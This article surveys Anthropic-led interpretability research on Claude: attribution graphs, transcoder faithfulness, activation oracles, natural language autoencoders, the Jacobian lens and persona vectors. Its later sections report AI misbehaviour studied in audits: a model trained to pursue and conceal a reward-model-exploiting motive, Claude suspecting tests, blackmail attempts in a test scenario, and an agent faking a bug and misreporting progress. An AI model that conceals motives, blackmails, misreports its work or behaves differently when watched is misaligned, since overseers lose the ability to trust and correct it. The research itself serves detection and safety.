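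They also swapped one state for another. They first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find suitable features, which gave a matching graph that led through California to Sacramento. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Swaps to places that are not American states required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

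Some matches between a graph and an experiment are more informative than others. Ameisen and colleagues note that direct effects of one feature on another are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the experiments use the same frozen attention as the graph. Effects further along the chain are a real test, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in what Claude writes, such as the answer "Sacramento".

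### What the graphs showed about Claude 3.5 Haiku

The couplet graph shows that the planning happened at the line break. Features on the last token of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Steering the planned word had an effect only at that token. The plan also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The second line reads "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and when the researchers traced the word "like", they found that the "rabbit" features had promoted it through features for making comparisons.

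Claude used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the answer at roughly 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. However, when they suppressed "ends in 9", Claude answered 91, although last digits of 6 and 6 would have given 92.

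There is a mathematical reason for the intermediate step that combines two particular digits. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. If the inputs from the two numbers are g(x) and h(y), then

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. The model first needs features for narrower combinations, much like the entries in an addition table.

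The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in many texts that contain no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the volume's publication year is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this version of the question contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. Claude's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

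Claude also used many of the same features in different languages. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The feature groups they judged multilingual contained 27 features, 20 of which were active on all three prompts, though only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning. English still had a special role, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

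Another set of graphs concerned hallucination, where a model makes up an answer. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it had no record of him. Features that represent being unable to answer appeared to be active by default in any conversation with a user. When the name was famous, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed these default features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named a sport seemingly at random, in one case chess.

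This suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a well-known paper he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. In another experiment, activating the features for unknown names did not make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

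### Where the graphs fail

These findings come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The error terms are one cause of failure, because they can influence features in the graph but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a scrambled-letter version of a request for password-stealing software, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

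Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. This is a problem when a researcher wants to explain why Claude made up a paper, because they need to know why the features for being unable to answer were switched off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, which works when they already suspect what is missing.

Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that each covered some. The labels can be wrong too, even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From ordinary text examples, they had thought that one feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding 6 and 9. Features for vaguer things, such as harmful requests, are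 presumably much easier to mislabel.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues say that searching for dangerous reasoning and finding none would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. A positive finding is more useful because researchers can then test it directly in the model.

### The missing account of attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. This sometimes hides the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Claude chose B. The graph linked this answer to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers searched separately and found three features that seem to mark the correct option in such questions,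 but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

The method fails to explain even some simple cases. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, models predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the first "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in tiny models with earlier methods, but the new graph shows only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression.

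They also suggested a remedy. How strongly one token attends to another depends on a score, and the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ p_i q_j m_ij

Here p_i is the activity of feature i on the token that is attending, q_j is the activity of feature j on the token it might attend to, and m_ij is a weight that can raise or lower the attention. In the example, one important pair would be "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The drawback is that a hundred active features on each token give 10,000 pairs. A model also has many attention heads, units that each compute their own pattern, and the interesting behaviour may be spread across several.

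Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem with a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the attribution graphs. The findings from March 2025 predate the method, so their graphs lack this information. In the graphs for the opposite of "small", for example, the link from the features for opposites to those for "large" appears to run through attention, so the researchers inferred it but could not trace it.

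### Do the traced circuits belong to the model?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly using a different method from the MLP's own. Researchers call a traced circuit faithful if it matches the steps that the original model takes. Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness on 20 prompts by switching off features one at a time. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects in the original model, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. They also disturbed the original and the copy in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

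They gave an example of how cross-layer transcoders in particular can mislead. In the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...", ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read but hid that interaction.

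In February 2026, Georg Lange and other researchers argued in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that this is more than an occasional side effect, because training can reward a transcoder for replacing a chain of steps with shortcuts. They built a tiny model by hand, so they knew its true circuit. The model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each with two possible values. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer checks whether both are true.

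The cross-layer transcoder they trained on this model reproduced its outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, four of its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Removing the second layer's only neuron breaks the model, but a researcher who trusted this circuit would conclude that the layer does no work.

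The penalty in the training loss helps to explain why. It depends on ‖V_i‖, the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's outputs to different layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has ‖V_i‖ = √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. If all are equally active, the single feature's penalty is half the four features' total, or less because tanh levels off. Training therefore favours having an early feature that is already active write to more layers over using a new feature in a later layer.

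Evidence from real language models is consistent with this but less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The researchers also studied how Google's Gemma 2 predicts the word "sell" in a standard software licence. Ordinary transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs alongside some memorised text. Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" in the real licence, and words such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested pure memorisation. But nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma 2, and the researchers accept that the ordinary transcoders could be wrong instead.

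If transcoders do have this bias, they would miss intermediate steps rather than add false ones, so the bias gives little reason to doubt Anthropic's finding of a Texas step, which the swap to California also supports. The direct connections from Dallas to Austin are more doubtful, because a biased transcoder might add that kind of shortcut.

One reader of the argument objected that the licence example might show only that this transcoder had missed a feature. Lange replied that this was the point, because the training loss encourages such omissions. The same reader suggested that a single-layer circuit could count as faithful in the toy model. Lange disagreed, because the real circuit has two separate steps and a transcoder is supposed to show how the model solved the task as well as reproduce its answers.

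Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and asked for a test of that. Lange thought the test was worth trying but argued that faithfulness requires more than passing it. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, and no test of their answers would tell them apart.

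In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic already expected something better to replace cross-layer transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, said that ordinary transcoders could also produce useful graphs. Lange and colleagues proposed changing the penalty so that it applies separately to each layer a feature writes to, but they had not tested this. A reader who had tried something similar on Alibaba's Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to how the active features were spread across the layers.

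## How can Claude's internal activity be turned into words?

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs leave researchers with features they still have to label, group and interpret. Between December 2025 and July 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published three methods that produce words directly. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, and a natural language autoencoder writes a description of it. The Jacobian lens lists the words that the activation makes Claude more likely to say.

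### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Four of the researchers worked at Anthropic. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

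h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h, so activations from different sources all arrive at a consistent strength.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the text that the activations came from, a task that needs no labels. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The remaining 64,000 were questions about instructions in a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate.

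The tests were quite different from this training. In one, the oracle had to find a secret word. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 to hint at a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Across four such tasks, the best oracles at least matched every earlier white-box method, and on three of them they also at least matched every black-box method.

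An oracle may also answer correctly just by recovering the nearby text, which activations hold a lot of information about, and answering as any reader would. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. With open-weight models, the oracle gave the right favourite food, sport and so on about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was right 35% of the time. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracle must have got some information from elsewhere, but most of its answers were still wrong.

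The oracles' wrong answers are hard to spot because they weren't trained to express uncertainty and they answer even when they have little information. They also don't show which part of an activation an answer is based on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says that oracles are hard to evaluate because they can recover the text from activations, and it identifies problems with the system-prompt questions and the word-prediction task. It proposes training on better conversations, using activations from several layers at once and injecting them more strongly, but says the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

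### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A question put to an oracle can suggest an answer, and researchers have to know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two language models and no questions. The activation verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The activation reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

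Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = average of ‖x − R(z)‖²

Here x is an activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description that the verbaliser writes, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild x from z. The researchers report the result as

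score = 1 − L / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed x̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor can learn by the usual method, which calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would change the loss. This doesn't work for the verbaliser, because its effect on the loss passes through a text. A tiny change to its parameters can't turn "rabbit" into a word slightly closer to "hare". It can only change how probable each word is. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. If p(z | x) is the probability that the verbaliser writes z when given x, the gradient of the loss with respect to the verbaliser's parameters is

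∇L = average of ‖x − R(z)‖² · ∇ log p(z | x)

This calculation requires only each description's error, so nothing has to pass backwards through the words. Suppose the verbaliser writes two descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor's error is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Training then makes the first description more probable and the second less probable.

At first, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because a language model does not normally receive an activation from its own later layers as input. The researchers therefore began with ordinary training on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. To produce these examples, they gave Opus texts that broke off partway and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. This training led to a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

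The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the initial training, the text became garbled even as the score improved. The researchers tested the finished autoencoders for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

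### Do the descriptions say anything useful?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tested them in five settings where they knew some of the information the activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three models, but some gains were small: on a set of classification questions, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that training improves the descriptions but don't show that these autoencoders are the best tool for such tasks.

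They also tested whether editing a description could change what Claude does. They returned to the couplet about the rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6, and took the description of the activation at the line break. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. This made the second line end in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some lines were odd.

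Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made Claude more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. They then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit mentioned no particular number, so it seems to have changed something Claude used to choose. However, Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

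Many of the most interesting descriptions concern things nobody can check directly, such as whether Claude suspects it is being tested. Anthropic used the method to look for such suspicions before it released Opus 4.6. To test whether these readings mean anything, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Signs of suspicion became less common or stayed the same in all eleven. The researchers recommend using the readings only for comparisons, because a rate of 20% does not mean that Claude believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

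### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

The descriptions often include invented details, which the researchers call confabulations. For one text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description included a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that did not appear in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text's subject.

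Such errors persist partly because the loss measures only the distance between two activations and does not check the description against the text. A description that names the wrong Korean source can still lead the reconstructor to an activation for Korean history, which is close to the right one. The two models also train together, so the reconstructor can learn to get useful information from phrases that are literally false. A false claim that the reconstructor ignores does not increase the loss.

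The measurements fit this account. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test any single claim reliably. Repetition was a better sign, since claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm important findings by other methods.

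All these checks test claims about the text Claude was reading, and the researchers accept that they don't establish how accurate the claims about Claude's thinking are. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could also infer something plausible that isn't in the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, describes a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs as implausible but not false, because nobody can completely rule out that the model was representing dogs.

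### Finding a hidden motive

The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included fake documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

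Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate it. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just notice the chocolate. The technology site Noqta (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the choice to known reward model biases.

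A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general data did not reliably help the auditor. It had features for particular preferences but none for the idea that connected them. Searching the documents from the model's initial training worked well by itself, and adding the natural language autoencoder did not improve the results. The natural language autoencoder therefore had an advantage when the auditor had no training data to search, or had so much that it looked in the wrong place.

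The method may also work less well on an unfamiliar model. The researchers had trained this autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for won't know which layer to choose, and trying many layers takes a lot of computing. For Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is also about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

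### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that gives a list of words instead of sentences. It extends the logit lens, an older technique that takes the residual stream partway through a model and applies the model's last step to it, skipping the layers in between. The logit lens works fairly well near the end of a model but gives mostly noise earlier on, because the later layers would still change the vector a great deal.

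The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates the average effect of those remaining layers. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each entry of an output changes when each entry of an input changes slightly. For layer k, the researchers calculate

J_k = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_k,t

where x_k,t is the residual stream at layer k and token t, and x_final,t′ is the final vector at the same token or a later one. They average over pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts. To read an activation x from layer k, they then calculate

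lens(x) = softmax(U · norm(J_k x))

U is the matrix the model uses to convert a final vector into a score for every token, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each row of U J_k, which the researchers call a J-lens vector, is a direction in the activations that corresponds to one token.

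The averaging matters because an activation can affect the output differently in different texts. Claude might complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" by first representing a spider. In that sentence, strengthening the spider representation would mainly make "8" more likely. In most other texts it would not, so across a thousand texts the effect on "8" should largely average out, while the tendency to say "spider" remains.

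There are more J-lens vectors than entries in the residual stream, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as everything that can be built by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, in positive amounts. It is not a separate region of the model or a fixed set of neurons. The J-space part of a typical activation accounts for less than 10% of the variance.

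To test what this small part does, the researchers swap one word for another. They first estimate how much of each word's vector an activation contains. If the amounts are c_a for word a and c_b for word b, with vectors v_a and v_b, the new activation is

x_new = x + (c_a − c_b)(v_b − v_a)

If an activation has 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant", swapping the two gives it 0.1 of "spider" and 0.9 of "ant" and leaves the rest unchanged. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs.

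### Can Claude report and control what is in the J-space?

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens just before the answer. When they swapped it for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This result alone is not very surprising, because the researchers had defined the J-lens by its effect on what the model says.

The researchers therefore compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. They obtained a direction for each concept without the J-lens, by recording activations when a user asked Claude to talk about it, and split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had only 6–7% of the variance, but when the researchers used it for the swap, the new word was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. With the outside part at the same strength, this happened in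 5% of trials, and in none when they also prevented the model from writing the concept back into the J-space in later layers. The definition of the J-lens still makes the first result more likely, but it was not obvious that the remaining 93% or so of the variance would matter so little. In related experiments on introspection, Claude could often name a word whose J-lens vector the researchers had injected.

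To test whether Claude could control its internal activity, researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Claude copied the sentence, and "orange" was at the top of the J-lens output in several layers. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. The target words almost never appeared without an instruction to think about them. When researchers told Claude to ignore a concept, its word appeared less often than when they told Claude to focus on it, but more often than with no instruction.

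This is weaker evidence of control than it first seems. In a further test, just mentioning a concept in the prompt could bring it into the J-lens almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it, so some of the effect comes from having read the word. The arithmetic is harder to explain this way, because neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt.

### Does Claude reason with it?

The spider question has an intermediate step that Claude never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues tried the same kind of swap on 50 questions like this. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new intermediate step in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

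Swapping the intermediate step ("spider" for "ant") took effect earlier than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the swap changes the answer directly, because both swaps should then work at the same layers. The researchers also repeated the comparison between the J-space and the rest of the activation on 90 questions. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

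Another experiment tested whether different tasks use the same vector. The researchers swapped the vector for one country, month, animal or number with that for another while Claude completed sentences that required different facts about it. If the tasks share a vector, swapping "France" for "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent that Claude gives. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because Claude does simple arithmetic outside the J-space or because the vectors for number words don't match the representations it uses.

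Some tasks don't seem to depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, Claude said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so Claude could still have drawn on the Spanish passage.

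A test with line lengths is more convincing. When Claude continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The information was evidently present in Claude in both cases, but it was in the J-space only when Claude had to state the number or do something new with it.

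The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, which suggests that written steps can partly replace the J-space.

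### Hidden reasoning and its limits

The J-lens could help with safety if the reasoning that matters passes through the J-space. In the blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When the researchers removed the vectors for a set of these words, the share of responses in which Claude said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Claude still refused in most cases, often because it considered blackmail wrong, so suspicion was only part of the reason it behaved well.

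If the words Claude could say also guide its silent reasoning, changing what it would say should change what it does. To test this, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then ran it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means openly presenting the fake as real. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test of honesty, removing such vectors undid only part of the improvement.

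Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space would be enough to catch dangerous behaviour. A model might carry out well-practised bad behaviour without using the J-space, just as Claude breaks lines without using it. The J-lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and a list of words does not show how they are related. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists. They have extended the method to longer words and phrases, but one extension tends to skip to the final answer and the other requires training two more models.

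### Is this a global workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run in parallel and outside awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where many of these processes can use it at once. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

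Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has a similar function, and they report some similarities in structure. The J-space carries meaningful content mainly between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, and later parts of the network amplify J-lens vectors much more than other directions. Its capacity is also limited. About 25 vectors are active at once, but when Claude read a list of unrelated words, only around six of the words were present at a time. The researchers do not claim that Claude has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, likewise compares the J-space's contents to information that is "consciously accessible", meaning that a person can describe, control and reason with it.

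Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They hold that being conscious of information just means that it has entered the workspace, so they see the J-space as evidence for one of their two criteria for machine consciousness. They see only preliminary signs of the other, the ability to monitor oneself. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a biological brain, or something more than any function a system performs, could accept every experiment and still reject their conclusion.

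Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences between Claude and the human brain. The brain keeps information in its workspace through signals that loop back, whereas information in a transformer moves only forward through the layers for each token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. Anthropic then ran more tests, including one in which it gave Claude a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later layers settled sharply on one country. The two neuroscientists say this suggests a system with limited capacity, but that it is still unclear whether its limits resemble those of humans.

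When the researchers removed the strongest J-lens vectors, Claude described its own processing in a flatter and more mechanical way. Its descriptions of how another person might feel on opening a letter changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid descriptions of experience in general, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude has any experience itself. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work demonstrates neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience.

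*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, concludes that the J-lens finds something significant that helps people understand models and make them safer, whether or not the J-space is like a global workspace. According to the review, the global workspace hypothesis led to useful predictions, but it is easy to read too much into explanations that come after the results. The reviewer also says the paper did little to change their view on whether models are conscious or matter morally.

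*Trying to grok Anthropic's global workspace paper* lists the use of one average Jacobian for many contexts among the method's simplifying assumptions, since the true Jacobian depends on the prompt and the token positions. A concept whose effect on the output varies greatly between texts could largely disappear in the average. The successful swaps show that the approximation is good enough for many concepts, but not how many it misses.

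Researchers can test the method on other models because it needs no labels and little computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model as part of the invited commentary. For a separate project, *JLence*, a programmer rebuilt the method from its description and used a laptop chip to run the experiments on small Qwen and Gemma models. Such work can show whether other language models have a similar structure, but the results for Claude come only from Anthropic.

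## What has the research found about character, emotion and self-knowledge in Claude?

Directions in a model's activations can represent things like bridges and state capitals, but some concern how the model itself behaves. Between August 2025 and April 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators published studies of character traits, emotions, and Claude's ability to report what is in its own activations.

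### Character traits as directions

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote, shows how to compute a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The experiments used two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the results are evidence about language models in general and only indirectly about Claude.

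Researchers start with two opposed system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one encouraging its opposite, and have the model answer the same 20 questions under each. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows this recipe, keeps only answers that get at least 50 on both. The researchers then average the residual stream over the words of the remaining answers and subtract one average from the other:

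v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average for the answers that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average for those that show its opposite. Anything the two sets share, such as the questions' topics, largely cancels out.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for such a vector: monitoring a model during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), filtering training data, and steering. The first two rely on measuring how far some activations h lie along the direction:

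s = h · v/‖v‖

If s rises during fine-tuning, the model is probably acquiring the trait. If s is unusually high for one training text, that text may teach the trait, and the developer can remove it beforehand. For steering, Moskvoretskii and colleagues use

h′ = h + cμ v/‖v‖

where μ is the average length of the activations at that layer. With c = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

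A developer can suppress a trait by subtracting the vector while a model writes. Chen and Arditi prefer preventative steering, which adds the vector while the model trains on the bad examples. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training tends to build less of it into the parameters. The developer then removes the vector before using the model. Chen and Arditi recommended this approach because models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in follow-up experiments.

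Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, confirmed that the steering reduces capability only slightly. They fine-tuned the same two models and a larger Qwen model on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination, and MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as they increased the steering. They also tested whether the models still refused harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

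| Trait in the training data | Model | Trait score with strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without steering and with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
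| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%, so the method only partly suppressed the traits. The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Some of this change may have restored refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened. But after sycophancy steering, the larger Qwen model complied with 59% of another set of unsafe requests, up from 42%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the changes in the hallucination rows are too large to dismiss easily, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed them.

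Traits also affect one another. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, a map is a better picture of a trait than a slider. Two traits that steering can easily change may interfere destructively when combined, while traits that a model already shows by default remain stable.

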